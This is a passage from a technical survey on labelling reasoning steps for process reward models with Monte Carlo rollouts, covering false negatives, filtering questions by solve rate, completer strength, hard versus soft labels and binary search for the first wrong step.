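If a completer that can't solve olympiad problems is given one with a correct opening step, all eight rollouts fail and the hard label marks the step as wrong. This is a *false negative*, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a real error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that completers can fail to produce a correct solution within the limited number of rollouts even when the step is correct.

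The usual practice of stopping at the first zero makes this more damaging. Suppose the first three steps of a flawless solution have values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. With eight rollouts each, their chances of at least one success are 34%, 34% and 57%. All three get at least one success only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of cases, the procedure marks one of these valid steps as wrong and discards all the valid steps after it.

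Hard questions also make positive labels less reliable. A step with one success in eight rollouts gets the same binary label as a step with eight in eight. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models this by assuming that the true success probability varies from step to step and that the rollouts are random draws from it. The fewer successes a positive step has, the more likely its true success probability is below any chosen reliability threshold.

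More rollouts help when the completer has a small chance of success, but not when it has effectively none. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the second case with a puzzle in which the model has to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. With ten branches of ten nodes each, their 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. They tried two reinforcement learning methods that use rollouts to reward individual steps, including the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues. Both gave every step an advantage of 0 because rollouts from before and after the step all failed, and raising the number of rollouts did not change this.

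Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger completers, which could solve 65% and 85% of the puzzles. These gave non-zero advantages about half the time or slightly more. The model in training still learned nothing useful, and its answers often turned into repeated characters. They believe the completers were too different from the model being trained.

Adding easier questions did work. When half the training puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model eventually learned the hard ones too, with only its final answers checked. The choice of easy puzzle mattered a lot. The model learned to try two branches and give up when the easy puzzles had only two, and to look up the answer without searching when the branches were very short. The experiment trained a model rather than labelling steps for a PRM, but the obstacle is the same, and the result suggests changing the questions before running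 more rollouts.

### Filtering questions by solve rate

The simplest protection is to measure the solve rate first and drop unsuitable questions. Before running OmegaPRM, Luo and colleagues had the completer attempt each of the 12,000 MATH training questions 32 times. They dropped questions it got wrong every time, because even valid prefixes would tend to fail, and questions it got right every time, because it might reach the right answer even from a wrong step.

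They note that this reduces the noise without removing it, and some arithmetic shows how loose the filter is. A question with a true solve rate of $p$ survives with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^{32} - p^{32}$$

A question with a solve rate of 1% still has a 27% chance of passing the filter, and at 5% the chance is 81%. The filter keeps a question that the completer solved once in 32 attempts, but the labels on it will mostly be wrong. If its true solve rate is 1/32, and the first step of a solution is valid but doesn't bring the answer any closer, all eight labelling rollouts from that step will fail 78% of the time.

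A developer could set a higher minimum, such as eight successes out of 32. At a solve rate of 25%, the same harmless first step would get eight failures in eight completions only 10% of the time. A higher minimum would also leave fewer hard questions in the training data, which may matter if the reward model will later grade hard problems.

### Bigger completers and better-prepared ones

The solve rate depends on the completer, so another option is to keep the questions and change the model. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA2 completers with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 160 hand-labelled steps from solutions to GSM8K training questions. With four rollouts per step, hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time for the 70B model and 85% for the 13B model.

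A sample of 160 steps has a margin of error of about five points, so those two figures don't show which model is better. The soft labels gave a clearer result. Those from the larger completers had lower cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the labels move away from the human ones.

They also trained the 70B completer on three sets of questions:

- The *normal* set was the GSM8K training set.
- The *weak* set was the same, minus the questions that the 160 test steps came from.
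- The *augmented* set was MetaMath, an expanded version of the normal set.

The weak set gave much worse labels than the other two. Wang and colleagues conclude that a completer should be trained on the questions before it labels solutions to them. This is a little surprising, since a model that has memorised an answer might produce it even after a wrong prefix. On these grade-school problems, the benefit of failing less often evidently outweighed that risk, but it may not for a completer that already solves nearly all the questions.

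A stronger completer reaches the right answer from more of the valid steps, which reduces false negatives, but it also corrects more mistakes in wrong steps, so more of those get labelled as correct. With the LLaMA2 models used in 2023, failing to solve problems from valid steps was probably the bigger problem, so a stronger completer helped. That may not be true of later models.

The *Athena* experiments show both sides of the trade-off. The team took 50 questions from PRM800K, ran eight rollouts per step with different completers, and compared the resulting hard labels with PRM800K's human labels. They then kept only the steps on which two completers gave the same label.

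| Completers | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|
| One 7B model | 78.2% or 80.1% |
| One 70B or 72B model | 83.4% or 84.7% |
| Two 7B models that agree | 82.3% |
| Two large models that agree | 85.6% |
| One 7B and one large model that agree | 93.8% to 95.2% |

Agreement between two similar models adds little because they tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a weak and a strong model make opposite ones. If a weak model can complete a solution from a prefix, it probably did so without repairing an error. If a strong model can't, the prefix probably contains an error and isn't just difficult to continue. The filter removes the steps where the strong model succeeds and the weak one fails, because those are the doubtful ones.

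The last three rows cover only the steps that were kept, so part of the gain comes from leaving out hard cases. Filtering also helped in training, but less. *Athena* reports a score of 74.1% on MathVista when a reward model trained on 5,000 filtered solutions picked one of eight solutions to each problem, and 73.1% when it was trained on 5,000 random ones. Adding more completers to the pair didn't significantly improve the labels.

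The strong model can also be too strong to produce useful labels. When Wang and colleagues used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as the strong completer in *Athena*, it marked more than 98% of steps as correct. Reasoning models write long solutions in which they check and revise their own work, so they usually reach the answer even when the steps they start from are wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has only 7 billion parameters, so size alone is a poor guide to how a completer will behave. Labels that are 98% positive contain almost no information about errors, and checking this share on a small sample would reveal the problem before a full run.

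### Where the errors fall

*SCAN* (self-denoising Monte Carlo annotation) is the most detailed study of how labelling errors depend on the match between question and completer. Ding and colleagues tested four completers on the 3,400 expert-annotated solutions in *ProcessBench*. Two were Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two were Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion.

Each completer attempted every question 16 times from scratch, and its solve rate was the share of correct answers, which the paper calls "self-confidence". The completer then ran eight rollouts from each step, and the first step from which none succeeded became the predicted error. Compared with the experts' label, this prediction could be right, too early or too late. A flawless solution counts as having its first error at infinity, so predicting any error in it is too early, and missing an error in a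 flawed solution counts as too late.

Predictions that came too early were mostly on questions with low solve rates. This pattern would be expected from false negatives, where the completer fails from a valid prefix because it can't do the rest of the problem.

Predictions that placed the error too late were concentrated, for the stronger Qwen model, on questions with high solve rates, where it could often repair the error and failed only after further errors had accumulated. For the Llama model, they were spread more evenly across solve rates. No single cut-off on the solve rate can therefore remove both kinds of wrong prediction, at least when the completer is good at correcting mistakes.

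Overall, though, the labels were more accurate where the solve rate was high. Ding and colleagues found that, of the solutions in which the rollouts had found no error, fewer contained a hidden mistake when the solve rate was at least 75%. When the rollouts found an error on these high-solve-rate questions but misplaced it, they usually put it too late, often by only a step or two.

Ordinary rollout labelling gave noisy results on 56.2% of the samples with the 8B Llama completer and on 51.8% with the 7B Qwen completer.

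### How SCAN changes the labels

To choose questions, the method built on these findings first has a model write 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training questions, which gives a fairly precise solve rate for each question. If the solve rate is high, solutions with a right final answer go into the training data labelled as fully correct, without any rollouts. Solutions with a wrong final answer get step-by-step rollouts only if the question's solve rate is above a threshold. The same model writes the solutions and completes them, so its solve rates apply to both tasks.

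This differs from the OmegaPRM filter mainly in how it treats the easiest questions. Luo and colleagues drop a question that the completer always solves. Ding and colleagues can still use solutions to such a question as positive examples, though it has no wrong solutions to run rollouts on.

The second change corrects for the strength of the completer. If $c_t$ is the success rate after step $t$ and $S$ is the solve rate on the question, the corrected score is

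$$\hat{c}_t = \min\left(\frac{c_t}{S},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a strong completer solves a question 80% of the time and succeeds from a certain step 60% of the time. A weaker one solves it 40% of the time and succeeds from the same step 30% of the time. Their raw soft labels for the step are 0.6 and 0.3, but both corrected scores are 0.75, because the step lowers each completer's chance of success by a quarter.

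The third change allows for predictions that come slightly too late. Steps well before the predicted error keep the ordinary hard label. The two steps just before it get the corrected score instead, since the real error may well be in one of them. Here is how that works for a made-up solution with a solve rate of 0.8 and eight rollouts per step:

| Step | Successes out of 8 | Hard label | SCAN label |
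|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 / 0.8 = 1.09, capped at 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.31 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake is most likely at step five, where the success rate drops sharply. The hard labels put it at step six, probably because the completer repaired the mistake twice. The SCAN label of 0.31 trains the reward model to give step five a low score, while step four, which did no damage, keeps its full score.

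Ding and colleagues found that a window of two steps worked best. The model learned the misplaced errors when there was no window, while a window covering the entire solution made every label soft, which was also noisy.

Dividing by the solve rate assumes that a weak completer is weaker by the same factor at every step, which can't be right near the end of a solution. When one line of arithmetic remains, even a poor completer should succeed almost every time after a valid prefix. If the solve rate is 0.4, a success rate of 0.4 at that point suggests an error in the prefix, yet the corrected score is 1. The division also can't correct the score of a valid step whose completions all fail, because zero divided by the solve rate is still zero. Only the choice of questions protects against that, so the correction is safest on questions with high solve rates, which the method already selects for.

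Using *ProcessBench* as a stand-in for their own data, Ding and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure cut the noise from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer. The smaller reduction for Qwen fits the earlier pattern, since its late predictions occur on exactly the questions the filter keeps.

### What the reward models gained

The headline result in *SCAN* is a rise in *ProcessBench* F1 from 19.9 to 59.1, using about 6% of the usual inference compute. The 19.9 is the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct when asked to find errors, before any training as a reward model. The same model trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data scores 28.9, which is a fairer baseline for judging the new labels. The 6% refers to labelling with the 1.5B completer, and the reward model trained on that data alone scores 56.8. To reach 59.1, *SCAN* added data from two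 larger completers.

Even so, a 1.5B model produced labels about as useful on average as human ones, since the same reward model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5. The average hides a large difference between easy and hard problems:

| Test set | F1, SCAN data | F1, PRM800K | Flawless solutions passed, SCAN data | Flawless solutions passed, PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.9 | 68.2 | 90.7% | 95.3% |
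| MATH | 65.3 | 62.6 | 73.6% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 45.9 | 50.7 | 47.8% | 87.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 44.2 | 44.3 | 53.1% | 86.3% |

On the two olympiad-level sets, the model trained on rollout labels rejects about half of the flawless solutions. One plausible cause is the choice of questions. The method favours questions that a small completer can usually solve, so the reward model is trained on few valid steps from difficult problems and may classify unfamiliar reasoning as an error. PRM800K also takes its questions from MATH, but human graders can label a valid step on a question that a small model would never solve. The two datasets also contain solutions by different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause.

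Adding easier problems from GSM8K to the *SCAN* data helped somewhat, but the model made so few mistakes on them that it had to write many more solutions to produce wrong ones worth labelling. Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the question. A reward model that will grade olympiad solutions therefore needs a completer that can solve a reasonable share of olympiad problems without correcting most of the errors it is given.

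## Choosing the number of completions and turning counts into labels

A developer has to decide how many rollouts to run from each prefix, and what label a step should get when, say, three of them succeed. The usual number is eight, which *Math-Shepherd*, Luo and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all used. In the MiPS paper, Wang and colleagues used 32 for grade-school problems and short programs and 8 for MATH. More rollouts always improve soft labels, so the only limit there is budget, but they can make hard labels worse.

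### Rollouts as coin tosses

Think of each rollout as the toss of a biased coin that lands on the right answer with probability $p$. Here $p$ is the value of the prefix for the chosen completer, and $k$ is the number of rollouts per step (the $N$ of the earlier formulas, renamed to keep it apart from best-of-$N$). The soft label is the share of successes, and its standard error, the typical distance from the true $p$, is

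$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

With $k = 8$ rollouts, the standard error of the soft label is about 0.18 at $p = 0.5$. It is smaller near the ends of the scale, at about 0.11 for $p = 0.9$. A step with a true value of 0.5 gets a soft label from 2/8 to 6/8 about 93% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

A hard label marks a valid step as incorrect if all $k$ rollouts fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$ if each rollout succeeds with probability $p$. It marks an invalid step as correct if the completer repairs the mistake at least once, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^k$ if each rollout repairs it with probability $q$. The table shows both error probabilities for a valid step that is hard to finish ($p = 0.1$) and an invalid one that the completer rarely repairs ($q = 0.05$).

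| Rollouts per step | Standard error of the soft label at $p = 0.5$ | Valid step marked wrong | Invalid step marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 90% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 66% | 19% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 43% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 19% | 56% |
| 32 | 0.09 | 3% | 81% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.1% | 96% |

Xie and colleagues write the soft label as the mean of the $k$ outcomes and the hard label as their maximum. The mean stabilizes as outcomes accumulate, whereas an extra rollout can change a hard label from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0.

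It follows that hard labels have a best number of rollouts. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the steps is invalid. One more rollout rescues a valid step that has failed so far with probability $p(1-p)^k$, and spoils an invalid step with probability $q(1-q)^k$. It therefore improves the labels on average only as long as

$$(1-\pi)\,p\,(1-p)^k > \pi\,q\,(1-q)^k$$

If the two kinds of step in the table are equally common, the best choice is 13 rollouts, but 37% of the labels are still wrong. The steps in the table were chosen to be difficult. In an easier mixture, 70% of the steps are valid with $p = 0.6$ and 30% are invalid with $q = 0.1$. The expected accuracy is then 69% with one rollout, 88% with four, 76% with 16 and 70% with 64. With 64 rollouts, nearly every step is labelled "correct", so the accuracy is roughly the share of valid steps.

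*Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), which studies when a model should abstain from a question, measured how often more sampling turns a zero into a success, for whole questions on four benchmarks. Of the questions with no success in 8 attempts, 19.31% had one by the 16th. Between 16 and 24 attempts, only 0.43% of the remaining zeros changed, and between 24 and 32 none did. The paper settles on 16 attempts because a question with a true solve rate of 17% then has about a 5% chance of producing a zero.

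This sudden stop suggests that the questions mostly fell into two groups, those the model solves fairly often and those it practically never solves. If many had solve rates around 5%, some would still have been getting their first success well past 24 attempts. Steps may behave differently, because a prefix with a mistake that the completer occasionally repairs can also get its first success late, and that success makes the label less accurate.

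### Math-Shepherd's check against human labels

The 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps in *Math-Shepherd* show this pattern in real data. The largest completer's hard labels were most accurate at four rollouts, at 86%, and accuracy declined as the number of rollouts rose towards 256. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to false positives, as the coin-toss model would predict. With so few steps, the exact position of the peak is uncertain, but one should expect a decline after it with any completer that sometimes repairs mistakes.

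The best number of rollouts depends on the completer and the questions, so four is not a general recommendation. If the completer in the easier mixture above were weaker, with $p = 0.2$ for valid steps and $q = 0.02$ for invalid ones, the peak would move from 4 rollouts to 16. Wang and colleagues used eight when they built their dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter completer and problems from both MATH and GSM8K. Eight may well have been closer than four to the best number for that completer.

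On the cross-entropy measure, which penalises confident mistakes most, soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts rose, but hard labels did not. Part of the improvement probably comes from more rollouts replacing many 0s and 1s with fractions. With one rollout, a soft label is always 0 or 1, so every mistake is a confident one. The paper's limitations section states that annotation quality rises with the number of rollouts. This fits the soft-label results, but the team trained its reward models on hard labels.

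Wang and colleagues chose hard labels for convenience. With them, they could train an ordinary language model to output one of two tokens, meaning "has potential" and "no potential", without changing its architecture. They found no substantial difference between reward models trained on hard and soft labels, and suggested that the hard labels may already have been good enough.

### Where to put the cut-off

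Requiring more than one success makes lucky repairs less likely to pass an invalid step. With eight rollouts, requiring two successes cuts the chance of passing the invalid step with $q = 0.05$ from 34% to 6%. But it also raises the chance of rejecting a valid step with $p = 0.1$ from 43% to 81%, and one with $p = 0.3$ from 6% to 26%. Since most steps in a typical dataset are valid, the harm from rejecting more valid steps can easily outweigh the benefit of passing fewer invalid ones.

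Zhang and colleagues tested this on 3 million training samples with eight rollouts per step. They raised the success rate that a step needed for a positive label, trained a new reward model each time, and measured its *ProcessBench* F1 and its best-of-8 accuracy:

| Success rate must exceed | *ProcessBench* F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 65.5% |
| 1/8 | 40.2 | 65.3% |
| 2/8 | 39.0 | 65.0% |
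| 3/8 | 37.9 | 64.8% |
| 4/8 | 36.6 | 64.9% |
| 5/8 | 35.6 | 64.5% |
| 6/8 | 33.6 | 64.6% |
| 7/8 | 29.5 | 64.4% |

The lowest cut-off did best on both tests, although the best-of-8 differences are small. The strictest cut-off labels a step positive only if all eight rollouts succeed. A valid step from which the completer succeeds 90% of the time then gets a negative label 57% of the time, and five such steps in a row all get positive labels only 1.5% of the time. Each wrong negative label also removes the valid steps after it from the training data.

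*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* found the same thing for problems with images, using a public dataset with 16 rollouts per step. The test set was VisualProcessBench, which has 2,866 solutions with human labels on each step. For a reward model built on InternVL2.5-8B, requiring more than one success lowered F1 from 65.1 to 64.3, and requiring more than two lowered it to 63.0. For a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, F1 fell from 65.6 to 65.3 and then to 62.7.

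These results concern 8 and 16 rollouts, where the available cut-offs are coarse. With 64 rollouts, a developer could require at least seven successes. An invalid step with $q = 0.05$ would then pass only 4% of the time, compared with 96% if one success were enough, and a valid step with $p = 0.3$ would almost never fail. A valid step with $p = 0.1$ would still be hard to tell from a repaired invalid one. A fixed cut-off also does not adjust for how hard the question is. The relative rule of Zhao and colleagues does this by comparing each success rate with the one before it, which may be why a fairly strict version slightly beat the ordinary hard label.

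### Training on the fraction itself

Soft labels avoid the cut-off altogether by giving the reward model the success rate as its target. The usual training loss is the same cross-entropy as for hard labels. For a predicted score $r$ and a label $c$ it is

$$-c\,\log r - (1-c)\log(1-r)$$

*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on soft labels and argues that they preserve information about uncertainty, because estimates near 0.5 contribute weaker gradients and so regularise the training. This is only partly right. The gradient with respect to the model's output, before it is converted to a probability, has size $|r - c|$, the gap between the score and the label. If the model gives a valid step 0.9, the gradient has size 0.4 when the label is 0.5 and 0.1 when the label is 1. The label of 0.5 therefore has the stronger effect, and it lowers the valid step's score, which is the wrong direction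 if the score is meant to express validity. A label of 0.5 also needn't be uncertain, since after a thousand rollouts it would be a precise estimate that the completer succeeds half the time.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* argues that using a fraction such as 5/8 as the label treats a noisy observation as the true success probability, so a model may learn the noise. It proposes using the count as supervision instead, in this case five successes in eight trials. For a model that outputs a single probability, the two treatments are nearly the same. The probability of $m$ successes in $k$ trials is proportional to $r^m(1-r)^{k-m}$, and its negative logarithm is $k$ times the cross-entropy above with $c = m/k$, plus a constant. If every step has the same number of rollouts, both losses have the same minimum. Counts make a difference when the number of rollouts varies between steps,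 since 50 successes in 80 should weigh more than 5 in 8, or when the model also predicts how reliable its estimate is.

### Comparing pairs of steps

Luo and colleagues tried a third option. Their method often produces several candidate next steps from the same prefix, so they can train the reward model to prefer the better one. Let two candidates have success rates $c_A$ and $c_B$, both above 0. Imagine one rollout from each. If only one succeeds, its step wins, and if both succeed or both fail, each step gets half a win. The probability that $A$ wins is then

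$$c_A(1-c_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[c_A c_B + (1-c_A)(1-c_B)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c_A - c_B)$$

With rates of 6/8 and 2/8, the target is a 75% preference for $A$.

The target depends only on the difference between the rates, which removes the effect of a promising or hopeless prefix, much as the advantage does. But it also discards the absolute level, so a pair at 0.9 and 0.7 produces the same target as a pair at 0.3 and 0.1. The model therefore has less information about which scores should count as correct, which is a handicap in tests that require a yes-or-no verdict on each step.

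Luo and colleagues ran such a test and found that soft labels gave an accuracy of 70.1%, pairwise training 64.2% and hard labels 63.3%. They used soft labels for their main results.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Hard labels did better in other studies, sometimes by a wide margin. The table gives scores as percentages or F1, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study | What the test counts as correct | Soft | Hard |
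|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Step labels of unstated origin | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Wang and colleagues (MiPS), Mistral model | Final answer of the chosen solution | 80.3 | 79.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all data | Experts' location of the first error | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtered data | Experts' location of the first error | 49.3 | 66.5 |
| *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, InternVL model | Human step labels | 61.5 | 65.1 |
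| The same, Qwen model | Human step labels | 62.2 | 65.6 |

Luo and colleagues' result is the hardest to interpret. They describe their test set as small and built from MATH test problems, but don't report who or what labelled its steps. If rollouts supplied the labels, the test measured how well the reward model predicts the completer's success, and a model trained on success rates should do well on it. The small test set also makes the accuracies less precise. With 200 steps, for example, the margin of error on each accuracy would be about six points, nearly as large as the gap between soft and hard labels.

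The MiPS experiment judges reward models by the final answers of the solutions they choose, and there the winner depends on how one combines the step scores. Wang and colleagues compared taking the lowest score in each solution with taking the highest, using GSM8K problems, eight rollouts per step and three base models of 7 billion parameters:

| Labels and scoring rule | Llemma | Llemma, MetaMath-trained | Mistral, MetaMath-trained |
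|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, highest step score | 54.7% | 72.4% | 80.3% |
| Soft, lowest step score | 51.2% | 70.1% | 77.8% |
| Hard, highest step score | 50.2% | 68.9% | 78.1% |
| Hard, lowest step score | 52.4% | 70.8% | 79.2% |

Hard labels do better by about a point under the lowest-score rule, and soft labels do better by two to four points under the highest-score rule. According to MiPS, an imperfect completer makes soft labels too low, so the lowest-score rule picks up false alarms, while hard labels tend to be too high, which hurts the highest-score rule. When each kind of label is used with the rule that suits it better, soft labels lead by one to two points on all three models.

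Zhang and colleagues got a different result in a best-of-8 test on unfiltered data, where hard labels beat soft ones under every scoring rule they tried. Using only the last step's score gave 66.9% for hard labels and 65.5% for soft ones, and using the lowest step score gave 64.0% and 63.7%. They trained the hard-label model with cross-entropy and the soft-label model with mean squared error, so the labels weren't the only difference. Luo and colleagues used cross-entropy for both.

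On *ProcessBench*, Zhang and colleagues found no difference until they kept only the solutions where a language model judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. After this filtering, which halved the data to 1.5 million samples, the difference was 17 points. They believe noise had hidden it. They object to fractional labels on correct steps, and also point out that eight rollouts give only a crude estimate.

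The filter is a further reason to expect this gap. It checks whether the *hard* label agrees with the judge, so the remaining hard labels mostly indicate whether a step is valid. It doesn't change the soft labels, so a step that both the judge and the rollouts accept can still have a soft label of 3/8. The filtered comparison therefore uses a test of validity to compare hard labels that largely express validity with soft labels that still express the chance of success. This is good evidence for using hard labels after such a filter, but weaker evidence that they are better in general.

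The experiments with images used no filter, and hard labels still scored more than three points higher on both models. A badly placed cut-off at test time can't explain the result either. A model trained on success rates might give a valid step on a hard question only 0.3, which a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would reject, but the testers chose the best single cut-off for each model on separate data. Even so, no single cut-off can suit every question, because 0.3 may mean a valid step on one and a serious error on another.

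Hard labels match or beat soft labels in every comparison here that uses human judgements of steps as the standard. Soft labels do better in one test on final answers and in another where it is unclear how correctness was judged. A developer who wants to find errors should probably start with hard labels, and one who wants to rank finished solutions should try both, along with several ways of combining the step scores.

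### What a single success is worth

To work out how much less reliable a positive label is when few rollouts succeed, *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* uses a Beta–Binomial model. Across steps, the success probability $p$ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with two parameters $a$ and $b$ that set its shape. Given $p$, the number of successes $m$ follows the coin-toss model. Once the count is known, the updated distribution for $p$ is again a Beta distribution:

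$$p \mid m \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(a + m,\; b + k - m)$$

The probability that $p$ is below a chosen reliability threshold $\tau$ follows directly. The paper leaves $a$, $b$ and $\tau$ open. For a concrete case, take $a = b = 1$, which makes all values of $p$ equally likely beforehand, and set $\tau$ at 25%:

| Successes in 8 rollouts | Probability that $p$ is below 25% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 1 | 70% |
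| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 5% |

A step with only one successful completion gets the hard label "correct", even though its chance of success is probably low.

A step with only one success in eight completions may still be valid. On an easy question, where the completer succeeds from valid steps 60% of the time, a valid step would produce exactly one success in eight less than 1% of the time, while an invalid step with $q = 0.05$ would do so 28% of the time. One success is then strong evidence of an error. On a hard question, where the completer succeeds from valid steps 10% of the time, a valid step would produce exactly one success 38% of the time, so the count is almost no evidence either way. According to the paper, stricter cut-offs fail for the same reason. Low counts come from both difficult valid steps and invalid steps that the completer repaired by luck, and a higher cut-off rejects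 both.

Its answer is to keep the ordinary hard labels and choose solutions where they are more trustworthy. Each solution gets a Balanced-Information Score:

$$\big(f(1-f) + \alpha\big)\,R$$

where $f$ is the share of its steps with positive labels, $R$ is the average success rate of those positive steps (set to 1 if there are none), and $\alpha$ is a small constant, normally 0.05. The term $f(1-f)$ is largest when half the steps are positive, so the score favours solutions that contain both correct steps and errors. $R$ penalises positive labels that depend on a few lucky completions.

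One example from the paper is a ten-step solution for finding the zero of a linear function. The first four steps have success rates of 14/16, 14/16, 15/16 and 14/16. The fifth step turns $-6 = 2a - 10$ into $6 = 2a$, and every rollout from there on fails. With $f = 0.4$ and $R = 0.89$, the score is 0.26. If the four positive steps had only one success each, the score would be 0.02. A solution whose rollouts all succeed scores 0.05.

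On the InternVL model, training on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5, compared with 62.9 for a random 10% and 65.1 for the full set of 565,000. The Qwen model needed the top 25% to match its full-data result. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing solutions with mixed labels. At 25% of the data on the InternVL model, random selection scored 63.4, selecting for mixed labels alone scored 64.7, and the full formula scored 65.5. Selecting for reliability alone scored 62.8, below random, probably because it favours easy solutions with few errors to learn from. The method reduces the compute needed for training but not for labelling, since it can rank a solution only after all its rollouts have run.

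## Finding the first wrong step by binary search

Running eight rollouts from every prefix of a 16-step solution takes 128 completions. If labelling stops at the first wrong step, most of them are unnecessary. Luo and colleagues find that step by binary search. They run rollouts from the middle of the solution, use the results to work out which half contains the first wrong step, and repeat with that half. This search is the core of their method, OmegaPRM.

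### Halving the solution

The search takes a solution with a wrong final answer, so the solution must contain an error. It tracks the latest prefix that has passed a test (initially the question alone) and the earliest prefix that has failed (initially the whole solution).

1. Run $k$ rollouts from the prefix halfway between these two.
2. If any rollout reaches the reference answer, the prefix passes, and the search moves to the steps after it.
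3. If none does, the prefix fails, and the search moves to the earlier half, which includes the last step of the failed prefix.
4. Repeat until the passing prefix and the failing one are a single step apart. That step is the first wrong one, and all the steps before it count as correct.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an error at step 7. The positions they test fit a solution of eight steps:

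| Prefix ends after | Success rate | The error must be in |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | 0.25 | Steps 5 to 8 |
| Step 6 | 0.5 | Steps 7 to 8 |
| Step 7 | 0 | Step 7 |

The success rate doubles between step 4 and step 6, probably because the completer has less left to do. The search checks only whether the rate is above zero, so this increase doesn't affect it.

For a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per tested step, binary search takes about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts, while testing every step takes $kM$. With $M = 16$ and $k = 8$, binary search takes 32 rollouts instead of 128, a fourfold reduction. The reduction grows with the number of steps, to almost elevenfold at 64 steps.

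It is smaller compared with a sequential search, which tests prefixes in order and stops at the first failure. If the error is equally likely to be at any of 16 steps, a sequential search tests 8.5 prefixes on average and halving tests four. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, measured the difference on 800 wrong solutions, using 48 rollouts per prefix:

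| Search | Prefixes tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Halving | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |

Solutions in the dataset average ten steps, so binary search needed about two fewer tests per solution than sequential search. It reduced tokens by 45% but rollouts by only 36%, presumably because sequential search always starts with the earliest prefixes, which need the longest completions.

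In 22,000 wrong solutions, Sun and colleagues found that the first error tends to come early on hard questions and late on easy ones. They therefore start the search about a quarter of the way through the solution on hard questions and three quarters of the way through on easy ones. This reduced the number of tests by only another 3%, because a ten-step solution rarely needs more than four tests anyway.

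Binary search produces no labels for solutions with right answers, so a training set needs those labels from another source. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the same midpoint rule for problems with images, in a dataset of 773,000 annotations. It adds about 180,000 solutions with right answers and marks every step in them as true. This takes little compute, but it mislabels any wrong steps in those solutions, which are common on hard problems.

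### What one wrong verdict does

Luo and colleagues state that the procedure assumes no false positives or negatives. Rollouts from any prefix before the first error must succeed often enough for $k$ of them to include a success, and rollouts from any prefix containing the error must never succeed. The verdicts along the solution then change from pass to fail only once, at the first error.

This pattern breaks when the completer repairs mistakes or when the question is too hard for it. The verdicts may then switch from pass to fail in several places. A sequential search always stops at the first switch, while a binary search can end at any of them.

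Suppose the first error is at step 3 of 16, and the completer occasionally recovers from it. If one of the eight rollouts from step 8 recovers, the search moves to steps 9 to 16 and never returns to the earlier steps. The table shows this case and the opposite one, in which the error is at step 13 but all eight rollouts from a valid step 8 fail by chance.

| Case | Verdicts in order | Step blamed |
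|---|---|---|
| Error at step 3, all verdicts right | 8 fails, 4 fails, 2 passes, 3 fails | 3 |
| Error at step 3, lucky repair at step 8 | 8 passes, 12 fails, 10 fails, 9 fails | 9 |
| Error at step 13, all verdicts right | 8 passes, 12 passes, 14 fails, 13 fails | 13 |
| Error at step 13, unlucky zero at step 8 | 8 fails, 4 passes, 6 passes, 7 passes | 8 |

After the lucky repair, the search labels the wrong step 3 and the five steps built on it "correct". It labels step 9 "wrong", even if that step follows properly from step 8. The three later verdicts are accurate, since those prefixes do contain an error, but they only narrow the search within the half that doesn't contain the first error.

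After the unlucky zero, the search labels the valid step 8 as the first error, and the data lose four more valid steps as well as the real error. The search can also place the error even earlier than the table shows. On a hard question, the completer usually has a lower chance of success from step 4 than from step 8, because more of the problem remains. Completions from steps 4, 2 and 1 may all fail in turn, and the search then marks step 1 as the first error.

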